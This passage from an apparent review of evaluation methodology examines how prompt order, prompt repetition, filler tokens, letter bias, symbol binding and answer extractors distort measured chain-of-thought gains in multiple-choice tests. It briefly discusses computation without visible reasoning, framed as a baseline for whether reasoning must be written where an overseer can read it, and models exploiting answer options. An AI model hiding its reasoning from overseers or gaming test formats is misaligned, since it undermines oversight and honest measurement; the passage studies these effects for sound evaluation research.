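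In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested this explanation on a related rearrangement. They moved the passage in four-option reading-comprehension questions from the beginning of the prompt to the end. Across 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy under label scoring fell from 69.26% to 54.54%, about what the models scored with no passage.

Unfamiliarity with prompts that put the passage last seems to explain little of the drop. Five solved examples in that order raised the low score by only 3.1 points, and the drop was about the same for models with and without instruction training. Ok and Lee also found that the models could repeat the options at the end of the passage at least as accurately as before, which suggests they had not forgotten them. Models in which every position can draw on the whole prompt, such as BERT, showed almost no drop. This is weaker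 evidence because those models are older and trained differently, and because a model that made little use of the passage in either order would also show no drop.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that let the options' hidden states include information from the passage. When Ok and Lee repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose from 54.54% to 62.76%, recovering more than half the loss. They also copied the options' hidden states from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt, which raised accuracy to 60.49% without changing the text.

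A third experiment kept the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, and accuracy fell to 42.46%. This is 12 points below the passage-last score, so the blocking must also have lowered accuracy in some other way, which makes this experiment a less reliable measure of the effect.

Chain of thought made the order matter less. The models scored 58.11% with the passage first and 50.64% with it last, a difference of 7.47 points, compared with 14.72 points for direct answers. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so the model can reconsider the options after reading the passage.

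Ok and Lee warn against comparing the levels of the two sets of scores, because they read the CoT answers from generated text and the direct answers from probabilities. Unreadable replies could also explain some of the narrowing. Even if they caused the whole fall in the passage-first scores from 69.26% to 58.11%, the same loss rate would have reduced the difference only from 14.72 points to about 12.4. Most of the narrowing must have another cause, unless unreadable replies were much more common in one order than in the other. An awkward order therefore seems to hurt direct answers more than reasoned ones, which inflates the CoT gain.

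### Giving the prompt twice

If models handle the early parts of a prompt less well because tokens there can't attend to later ones, repeating the prompt should help, since every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this at Google on seven commercial models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. They ran three multiple-choice benchmarks, each with the question first and again with the options first, plus two sets of mathematics problems and two tasks of their own, for ten tests per model and 70 in all.

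When models were told not to reason, repetition significantly improved 47 of the 70 results and significantly worsened none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only a handful of significant results, and some of those would be losses. The improvements were larger when the options came first, as the causal-attention explanation predicts. Repetition didn't make the replies longer, so the improvement can't come from the models writing out more reasoning.

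The most extreme result comes from a task that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the effect. The model reads a list of 50 names and then a request for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33% right with the prompt given once and 97.33% with the prompt given twice.

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved 5 of 28 results, worsened 1 and did not significantly change the other 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, study this habit in reasoning models and treat it as prompt repetition within the chain of thought (CoT). On this account, part of an ordinary CoT gain comes from the model having a second copy of the question, which the experimenter could have put in the prompt without asking the model to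 reason.

Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. This is consistent with the Google result, because repeating only the question doesn't give the model a second copy of any accompanying passage.

### A second look or more computation

Repeating the prompt lets the model process the early parts again with the later parts already in context, and it also adds positions where the model can do more computation before answering. Meaningless filler of the same length only adds positions, so comparing the two should show which change matters. Leviathan and colleagues found that padding their prompts with periods didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that processing the early parts again is what helps.

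Results differ for some newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) forced models to answer mathematics problems immediately, and compared a plain prompt with one that repeated the problem and one that added a line of counting ("1 2 3 ..."). The table gives accuracy on generated arithmetic problems, with ten copies of the problem or counting up to 100.

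| Model | Plain prompt | Problem repeated | Counting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Counting helped Opus 4.5 almost as much as repeating the problem, although the numbers contain no information about it. On a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.2% with five copies of the problem and to 51.0% with counting to 300. Rows of dots and lorem ipsum text worked about as well. The prompt described the filler as extra space to process the problem, and that description alone might have had some effect. But accuracy also rose with the amount of filler, from 49.0% with counting to 30 to 51.5% with counting to 1,000, which extra computation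 explains better than the prompt's wording does.

Neither method significantly improved GPT-4o's or DeepSeek V3's performance on this arithmetic, though both were among the models that Leviathan and colleagues tested. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites experiments in which two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, also did no better with filler than when they answered directly.

The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are harder to interpret, because repetition helped these models and counting didn't. They may have needed to see the text twice, or they may compute better on some kinds of added text than on others. An experiment with vision-language models makes the second possibility plausible. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a block with no useful content after an image and a question. They then had the model choose an answer letter with access only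 to that block and the word "Answer:".

The best blocks raised accuracy by up to 40.9 points over the word "Answer:" alone. Nearly all of this advantage disappeared when the block could not draw on the image and question, so the block's hidden states must have picked up information that the model could use. But for Qwen2.5-VL models, a plain white or yellow image barely raised accuracy, while an image of random noise raised it by 21 to 33 points. A model that fails to improve with one kind of filler, such as a row of periods, may therefore still be able to use added positions.

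These two effects of repetition have different implications for a low direct score. The loss from putting the options first is a format artifact, since the same model answers many more of the same questions in one pass when it reads the question first. With a gain from filler, the model has computed more than it did with the plain prompt, but it has still written nothing before its answer. The network processes the added positions in parallel, so they don't give it the long sequence of consecutive steps that a chain of thought allows. A repeated or padded prompt is therefore a fair no-reasoning baseline for testing whether reasoning has to appear where an overseer can read it. It measures what the model can do without writing, which may be more than it does when a user types a question once.

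For Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, the choice of no-reasoning prompt changes the size of the CoT gain but not the conclusion that CoT helps. Greenblatt reports that the model solved 90.6% of the problems when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. That is 45.4 points higher than with the plain prompt and 39.4 points higher than with the prompt with five copies.

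## Preferences for particular letters and positions

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues shuffled the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B's average score barely changed. A model with a steady average can still strongly prefer one letter, because a preference for A, for example, gains points when A is correct and loses them when it isn't. *Selection bias* is a model's tendency to pick certain letters or positions regardless of the options' content. It changes the CoT gain only if it lowers the accuracy of direct and reasoned answers by different amounts.

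### Moving every correct answer to one slot

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured the bias in 20 models. They applied label scoring to the 19 open models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose probabilities weren't available, they used the first token it generated. In one test, with no solved examples in the prompt, they moved the correct answer to every MMLU question to A, then to B, and so on.

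| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo in the original order and 3 points above it when every correct answer was A. Yet each model's average over the four arrangements is within about a point of its original score. On a benchmark that spreads its correct answers evenly, the gains and losses from the bias largely cancel. The bias still lowers both the original score and the average, because it leads the model to pick the wrong option on some questions where the choice is close.

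Zheng and colleagues measure the bias by computing a *recall* for each letter, which is the share of questions the model gets right when that letter is the correct answer. RStd is the standard deviation of these recalls, so a model with recalls of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% has an RStd of 11.2 points. A simpler count of how often the model picks each letter can suggest a bias that isn't there. If C were correct on 40% of the questions, a perfect model would pick C 40% of the time, but its recalls would all be 100% and its RStd zero. On MMLU, RStd was 5.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 for Llama 30B and 23.0 for Llama 2 7B.

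### Letter or position

The experiments on the collapse after a reasoning cue did not show whether the model favoured the letter A or the first position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two preferences by shuffling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Shuffling spreads the choices of a model that favours a position over all the letters, which evens out the letters' recalls, but the recalls stay uneven if the model favours a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo's RStd on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1.

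When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option in full, RStd fell to 1.0. So nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias came from the letters.

The evidence for the open models is harder to interpret because removing the letters also changed the scoring method. With no letters to compare, Zheng and colleagues compared the length-adjusted probabilities of the option texts. RStd on MMLU fell by an average of 6.4 points across the 20 models, but it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B and stayed high for several others. Zheng and colleagues conclude that letter preference is the main cause, and that position preference also exists but varies irregularly with the model and the task.

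They also found no pattern that would predict a model's favourite letter. Models of different sizes from the same family, with the same training data, had different preferences. A single model's preferences were moderately stable across subjects, but solved examples could change them. For example, Llama 30B avoided C with no examples in the prompt and favoured it with five. Any correction therefore has to be derived using the same prompt format it will be applied to.

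### Dividing out the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, assumes that a letter's probability is the product of two things, the model's standing preference for the letter and its belief in the option text beside it:

observed(dᵢ) = prior(dᵢ) × debiased(oᵢ) / Z

Here dᵢ is a letter, oᵢ is the text that carries it, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To estimate the prior, the experimenter rotates the texts through the letters. In the question about Earth's core, A labels basalt in the first run, iron in the second, magma in the third and quartz in the fourth, and the other letters shift in step. The prior for a letter is the geometric mean of its probabilities over the n rotations, rescaled so that the letters add up to 1:

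prior(dᵢ) ∝ exp[(1/n) Σ log observed(dᵢ)]

This works because every text appears once beside every letter. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the texts then contribute the same total to each letter, so only the letter preferences still differ. To save computation, PriDe rotates only a small sample, such as 5% of the test questions, and averages their priors. For every other question, it divides the observed probabilities by that average:

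debiased(oᵢ) ∝ observed(dᵢ) / prior(dᵢ)

With a 5% sample and four options, the procedure takes 1.15 times as much compute as a normal run, and it needs no answer key. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Observed | Prior | Observed ÷ prior | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 28% |
| B. iron | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 39% |
| C. magma | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 19% |
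| D. quartz | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 14% |

Label scoring picks basalt because A has the highest probability, 0.42. But this model gives A a probability of about 0.40 whatever A stands for, so 0.42 is hardly any evidence for basalt. B's probability of 0.36 is well above its usual 0.25, so dividing each label's probability by its usual value changes the answer to iron.

Dividing a probability by a constant is the same as subtracting a constant from the letter's score, so PriDe closely resembles Yan and colleagues' method of adding constants to the scores for "true" and "false". Unlike that method, PriDe doesn't need the answers to be equally common, but it assumes that the letter preference is about the same on every question and that, apart from this preference, the order of the options doesn't affect the probabilities the model gives them.

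The gains in accuracy are much smaller than the swings in the answer-moving test. For Llama 30B, PriDe changed 11.8% of the answers on MMLU. Of the changed answers, 31.4% went from wrong to right, 25.2% from right to wrong, and the rest were wrong both times. Overall accuracy rose from 53.1% to 54.0%. Across the 20 models, the average rise was 1.2 points.

Rotating the options on every question and averaging the four results raised accuracy by much more, 4.9 points on average, but took four times as much computation. Llama 30B reached 57.2%, and Llama 2 7B, which has a very strong bias, rose from 35.8% to 46.6%. Some of the gain may not come from removing a letter preference. Zheng and colleagues compare the procedure to pooling the judgments of several experts, which can also cancel other errors.

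### Chain of thought as a remedy

If reasoning removed the bias, comparing an uncorrected direct score with a CoT score would overstate the gain from reasoning. Zheng and colleagues tested whether reasoning removes the bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They prompted the model to reason with "Let's think step by step:", then asked for its answer in a second request. In a separate test without reasoning, they told the model that the options were in random order and should be considered fairly.

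| Condition | MMLU accuracy | ARC accuracy | MMLU RStd | ARC RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67.2% | 84.3% | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Chain of thought | 66.8% | 84.5% | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Direct, with warning | 66.3% | 84.2% | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Direct, average of four rotations | 69.8% | 85.0% | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Chain of thought (CoT) left the bias nearly as strong as before, so the bias probably had little effect on the measured CoT gains of −0.4 points on MMLU and +0.2 on ARC's harder question set. Correcting for the bias in only one condition would distort the gain. For example, comparing the rotated direct score of 69.8% on MMLU with the unrotated CoT score would give a gain of −3.0 points, although rotation would probably have raised the CoT score too.

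This result comes from one 2023 model, on questions where reasoning didn't help it. There is some reason to expect a different result where reasoning does help. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, so a letter preference matters most when the model is unsure. If working through a problem makes the model sure of its answer, the preference should influence the reasoned reply less than the direct one. Rotation's average gain of 4.9 points gives a rough idea of how far a direct score on MMLU could then fall short, at least for models of that generation.

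### Choosing an option and finding its letter

To answer with a letter, a model must judge which option is best and then produce that option's letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the ability to connect options with their symbols *symbol binding*. OpenAI's GPT-3 often lacked this ability. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, it chose A, for pizza. When the researchers reversed the list, it chose A again, which now meant French beans.

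Their test of this ability presents a question with its options in every possible order (24 for four options) and finds the option text the model chooses most often. The score is the share of orders in which the model chose that text. With four options, a model that always picks the same letter scores 25%, because each text appears under that letter in a quarter of the orders. A model that always picks the same text scores 100%, even if the text is wrong. On 100 school science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, scored about twice as high as GPT-3.

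In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated symbol binding with questions that require no knowledge. A typical prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested scored 100% when it could write the colour itself, so any error on the lettered version comes from the format. They also tested copies of Olmo 7B, an open model, saved at different stages of training. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, but some copies that passed still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

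The colour test would be an easy control to add to a no-reasoning baseline. A low score on a lettered exam is weak evidence of what a model knows if the model also fails the colour test. Passing the test would rule out a general inability to use letters as the reason for a low score, though the model may still favour one letter when it is unsure.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found where in the network this step happens. They ran the same question with the correct text under A and again with it under B, then copied the hidden state at the last position from one run into the other. In the instruction-trained version of Olmo 7B, copying at layer 24 of 32 was enough to switch the answer. A single *attention head*, one of the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, accounted for the effect. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the model first gave some probability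 to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the correct labels only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this late switch could explain why some models do poorly with unusual labels.

Models seem to choose an option before they choose its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to identify the winning option from the hidden state at several points in the prompt. They then reassigned the letters without moving the option texts. At the line break after the last option, the probes still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, where the answer is due, they identified the new letter but no longer the position. Wong and colleagues report that experiments altering the hidden states also support this two-stage account.

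They also found that a probe at the line break after each option could predict whether the model would choose that option. This suggests that the model marks each option as right or wrong while reading it and later looks for the mark, which some researchers call a "correct answer feature". The online post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that this can't be the whole mechanism. If a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't judge the first hand before it has read the second. If the options come before the question, it can't judge any of them while reading them.

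Yet the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B scored 91.8% on ARC-Easy with the options first and 98.6% with the question first. The attention heads that contributed most directly to the correct letter were nearly the same in both orders. The post takes this as a sign that the model uses a similar mechanism in both cases, one that doesn't depend on marks. It acknowledges that the same heads could carry different information in the two orders, and it covers only Llama 3 models.

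The post also examined only pairings of model and test with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, which excludes cases where putting the options first greatly reduced accuracy. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 17 points on MMLU when the options came first. A plausible reading of all these results is that when the question comes first, models use judgments they make while reading the options, but stronger models can manage without them.

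A model that answers directly has to choose an answer and find its letter in one forward pass. If it reasons in writing, it can name the chosen text first and look up the letter in a later pass. This should make binding easier, though none of these studies compared binding with and without reasoning.

### Scoring letters or full option texts

An evaluator who doubts that a model can match letters to answer options may score the option texts instead of the letters. Robinson and colleagues compared the two methods with five solved examples in the prompt, and Gu and colleagues did the same for OLMES. When scoring option texts, both groups showed the model the question without the list of options.

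| Model and test | Letter | Full option text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenBookQA | 41.4% | 57.4% |
| Codex, OpenBookQA | 83.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, ARC-Challenge | 93.7% | 69.0% |

Letter scoring understates the ability of models that are weak at binding letters to answers. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest 8 of the 15 models in OLMES scored near chance by letter but above chance by answer text. During training, the MMLU letter score of one version of OLMo 7B stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its text score. On OpenBookQA, scoring GPT-3's direct answers by letter instead of text would have made the CoT gain 16 points larger.

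Text scoring understates the ability of strong models. The probability of a text depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it answers the question. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question about which line comes from *Macbeth*, where the right answer may lose because its English is unusual. Longer texts also have lower probabilities, so the score depends on how the evaluator adjusts for length. GPT-3's score of 57.4% comes from dividing each text's probability by its probability without the question, and its score with no adjustment was 35.0%. A model that never sees the list of options also can't compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the list.

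OLMES evaluates every model both ways and keeps the higher score. This is a sensible rule for a no-reasoning baseline, which is supposed to show what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Taking the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result slightly, but the effect is small compared with differences of 16 to 25 points.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment without letters in effect used a third format, in which the model saw the list of options but the experimenters scored the texts. Without solved examples, average accuracy was lower than with letters, by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. With five examples, it was higher by 1.2 and 4.0 points. They advise against the format because it usually lowers accuracy, with only "a few cases" of improvement when the prompt has examples. However, their full results show that the average improved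 on all three benchmarks with five examples.

### When the options help

Visible options can also raise a score above what the model could achieve unaided. It can guess, rule out implausible options, or try each option to see which one fits. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, studied this with 25 models and 15 benchmarks, presenting the same questions with and without options. They compared three main conditions:

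- The model reasons and answers in its own words, without ever seeing options.
- The model sees the options first, then reasons and picks one.
- The model reasons without options, then sees them and picks one. Ordinary models must do so in a single token, while reasoning models, which always write a chain of thought, may reason again.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them. Small models sometimes did worse with options, apparently because the wrong ones misled them. Some of the large models' advantage is luck, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Raman and colleagues allowed for this by raising the score without options, s, to 0.75s + 0.25, as if the model had guessed on every question it got wrong, so 60% becomes 70%. Even after this adjustment,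 reasoning models tended to do better when they could see the options.

Another innocent explanation is that the model makes a small error and then picks the option nearest to its result. This accounted for about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only when given options.

The free-answer score also depends on an extractor that looked for the answer in a box at the end of the reply, so some of the 20 to 30 points may come from correct answers that the extractor missed. In another comparison, Raman and colleagues addressed this problem by giving credit if a model was right either in its own words or when it picked a letter afterwards. The three largest ordinary models still scored higher when they had seen the options before reasoning. The rule for reading the letter favoured reasoning before seeing the options, because the experimenters tried two ways of ending the prompt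 and kept whichever gave the correct letter the higher probability. Qwen3 models showed a wider gap when they had to pick the letter with their thinking mode off.

The rate at which models answered correctly in their own words but then chose the wrong option ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Symbol binding can evidently fail even after a model has written out its reasoning.

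Raman and colleagues also replaced one option with a statement that no other option was correct. This was the right choice on a quarter of the questions, so a model that always picked it would do no better than chance. Most models lost 10 to 20 points when they reasoned before seeing the altered options and, if they were reasoning models, again afterward. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time when it chose the new option, but chose it on only 58% of the questions where it should have. Elimination would produce this pattern, since a model that looks for the least bad option will often find one among the wrong answers. So would an ordinary reasoning mistake that matches a wrong option.

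None of these conditions is a plain direct answer, in which the model sees the options and picks a letter without reasoning, so the effect on the CoT gain must be inferred. Guessing alone shrinks the gain. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of problems directly and 80% with reasoning, a gain of 60 points. If each problem has four options and the model guesses blindly on those it can't solve, the scores become 40% and 85%, and the gain falls to 45 points.

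Shortcuts in the answer options could raise or lower the gain from reasoning. Some shortcuts need no reasoning. Raman and colleagues cite Turner and Kurzeja's finding that a simple decision tree gets almost 80% on TruthfulQA without using the questions. If a model picks up such cues in one forward pass, its direct score rises and the gain shrinks. Trying each option in turn takes many steps, so it should mainly help a model that reasons, which would increase the gain.

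To find out which effect is larger, a researcher would have to test direct answers and chain of thought, each with and without answer options. If the gain from chain of thought is much larger with options, the model is probably using part of its writing to rule out wrong answers. An overseer can still read that reasoning, but the gain then overstates how much writing helps the model with the same problem when it has no options.

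## One set of answers read by probabilities, rules, models and people

Raman and colleagues' extractor may have missed some correct answers. The most direct way to find out how often an extractor errs is to have people read the same replies. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* for eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Redux, which contains 5,700 MMLU questions that experts have reviewed and corrected.

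Each model answered under four prompts. The constrained direct prompt asked for the word "Answer:" and a letter. The free prompt asked for the correct answer without specifying a format. The CoT prompt asked for reasoning and then the same "Answer:" line, and the few-shot prompt contained five solved examples. Replies could be up to 512 tokens long.

Molfese and colleagues used three automatic methods to read the answers. For label scoring, they added "Answer:" to the end of the prompt. For the rule-based method, they wrote 18 text patterns, such as "Answer: A" and "correct answer is (A)", tried them in order and took the first match. The third method was xFinder, a language model fine-tuned to identify the option chosen in a reply, given the question and its options. It comes in versions with 500 million and 8 billion parameters.

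Four people then read 1,000 of the MMLU-Redux replies, 250 for each prompt, without seeing the answer key. They could mark a reply as having no valid answer. The table gives agreement with these readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the four letters are equally common, a kappa of 0 means agreement on 25% of replies, and a kappa of 90 means agreement on 92.5%.

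| Prompt | Label scoring | Rule | xFinder (8 billion) | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained direct | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Few-shot | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Free | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Chain of thought | – | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

With a strict format, the choice between the rule and xFinder hardly matters. The rule disagreed with the human readers on roughly 12% of the chain-of-thought replies, but on fewer than 2% of the replies to the constrained direct prompt. Most of the extraction errors in a comparison of those two prompts are therefore in the chain-of-thought replies.

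### Replies that extractors misread

When asked for the capital of France, one model answered "The capital of France is A. Paris", although Paris was option C. The rule returns A and marks the reply wrong. The human readers marked such replies as having no valid answer, because the letter and the text belong to different options. The model named the right city but gave it the wrong letter, which is a failure of symbol binding.

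In another reply, the reasoning ended with the conclusion that most Venus figurines come from Europe (option A), but the last line read "Answer: B. Africa". An extractor that looks for the last line returns B, and xFinder did not detect the conflict.

A misreading can also raise a model's score. When a model was asked which of four statements about the function x³ + 2x² − 9x − 18 was true, its reply marked each one correct in turn. Both xFinder and a rule that takes the first match return A. A happens to be the right answer, so the model gets credit for this reply.

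A high readable-answer rate doesn't rule out such errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports that Google's Gemma 3 models followed the requested format almost perfectly when they had to find an answer in a passage. The rule still substantially underestimated their accuracy, often because the answer was in the right place but too wordy to match the reference.

### The same CoT gain with two extractors

Molfese and colleagues report accuracy for every model, prompt and method, so readers can calculate the CoT gain twice from the same replies. The table shows both gains for MMLU-Redux, with the constrained direct prompt as the baseline.

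| Model | Direct, rule | CoT, rule | Gain | Direct, xFinder | CoT, xFinder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1% | 37.7% | −5.4 | 43.3% | 43.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 38.8% | −5.4 | 44.3% | 44.9% | +0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.4% | 53.0% | −4.4 | 58.1% | 58.0% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 70.6% | +3.8 | 66.8% | 71.6% | +4.8 |
| Average of all eight | 57.7% | 57.6% | −0.1 | 57.9% | 60.3% | +2.4 |

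Reasoning lowers the scores of three of the models by 4 to 5 points when the rule extracts the answers, but makes almost no difference to them when xFinder does. The direct scores barely change between the two methods, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from extracting answers from the CoT replies.

A researcher who uses the free prompt as the direct condition can make the opposite error and overstate the gain from chain of thought. On OpenBookQA, the rule scored Qwen2.5 7B at 77.0% with the free prompt and 88.8% with chain of thought, a gain of 11.8 points. xFinder scored the same free-prompt replies at 85.2%. With the constrained prompt, the rule gave 87.2%, which reduces the gain to 1.6 points, or 8 of the 500 questions. The free prompt is also a poor baseline because it lets the model reason before it answers. By xFinder's scoring, the eight models did 1.7 points better with the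 free prompt than with the constrained prompt on MMLU-Redux, and 2.5 points better on the science and mathematics questions.

xFinder's CoT scores may be somewhat too high. The human readers found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 CoT replies, against 5 of the 250 constrained direct replies. Of the 29, 11 gave conflicting answers and 10 hit the token limit. xFinder's training taught it to report such cases, but when it disagreed with the human readers, it had usually returned a letter for a reply that they considered invalid. If an extractor gave random letters to all of these replies, it would raise the CoT score by 2.9 points and the direct score by 0.5. That would add 2.4 points to the gain, as much as the whole average gain in the table. The true effect is unknown, because the letters aren't random. In the Venus reply, for example, the closing letter is simply wrong. The gain of 3 to 5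 points for the better models is safer, since the rule finds nearly the same gain for them.

An extractor may also work out the answer itself. To test this, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder artificial replies that listed all the options and stated that one of them was right, without naming it. The 8-billion-parameter version should have reported no valid answer, but it picked a letter for 58.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of its picks were correct. On ARC-Challenge, it picked a letter for 67.6% of the questions, and 82.3% of those picks were correct. The replies were designed to provoke this error, so the rates don't apply to ordinary text, but the results show that a capable extractor can give a weaker model points for questions that model never answered.

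The smaller version of xFinder also picked letters, but only 29.3% of its picks on the same MMLU-Redux test were correct, not far above guessing. Its average kappa with the human readers was 95.2, compared with 95.3 for the larger version. The smaller extractor therefore seems the better choice for scoring a weak model.

### First tokens and written answers

Label scoring agreed poorly with the human readers under the free prompt. Wang, Ma and colleagues had reported this kind of disagreement the year before in *My Answer is C* (2024). They asked six models for a single letter, then compared the choice in the written reply with the one that label scoring gave at the reply's first position. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of the questions for Llama 2 7B and on 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B.

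They also needed a way to extract answers from the written replies. On a set of opinion-survey questions, searching for a capital letter followed by a full stop matched the human reading for 55% of the replies. A 7-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on about 1,000 labelled replies matched it for 99%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Look at the Text*, adding a Gemma model and comparing the two methods' accuracy on MMLU.

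| Model | First token | Written answer | Replies where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

The more often the two answers differed, the more the first token understated the model. PriDe, which corrects for letter preferences, didn't close the gap for Gemma 7B or Llama 2 7B.

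But the higher score is a fair no-reasoning baseline only if the answer comes first in the reply. In one labelled reply in *Look at the Text*, the model wrote that the least common multiple of 4 and 10 is 40, "so the answer is (C) 40". The correct multiple is 20. Still, the model wrote a step of working before its letter, although such prompts asked only for a letter. If many replies reached the right answer this way, part of the difference between the two columns would be a real benefit of written reasoning.

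This is unlikely to matter much for Gemma. It usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token and Gemma could not write out any reasoning before it. Most of its 20.6-point difference is therefore a format artifact. Llama 2's replies vary more, and neither paper reports accuracy separately for replies that begin with the letter.

In Molfese and colleagues' constrained direct condition, label scoring after the word "Answer:" gave Llama 2 7B 43.4%, and applying the rule to its written replies gave 43.1%. The two methods were within a point of each other for all eight models. This suggests that Llama 2's low first-token score in the earlier experiments came mainly from scoring a letter where the model was about to write something else, though the comparison is loose because the questions and prompts differ.

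The experiment described earlier avoids this problem by forcing the reply to open with "Answer:". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) proposes, as a general remedy, writing the start of the model's reply for it.

Refusals distort the comparison in the other direction. Llama 2 7B refused every one of the 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, about 6% of the benchmark, so it got no credit for them in the written score. Label scoring still yields a letter for each one. The written score on those questions is too low as a measure of what the model can work out without reasoning.

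### A model as judge across twelve prompts

If a faulty method of reading answers penalises some prompt wordings more than others, a better method should make scores vary less between prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. The multiple-choice templates differed in wording, in the requested answer format, and in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers.

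For multiple-choice questions, the conventional score compared the probabilities of the options. For the alternative, the model wrote a reply and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% by probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, its average was 90.3% and the standard deviation 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

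The judge also made the ranking of the models more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this by the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if the models always come in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the four open models, the judge raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenBookQA, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on the hardest GPQA questions, where the order still changes a lot between templates. They also report higher correlations for the judge when three commercial models are included. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models score well above the open ones with every template, which makes the order easier to preserve.

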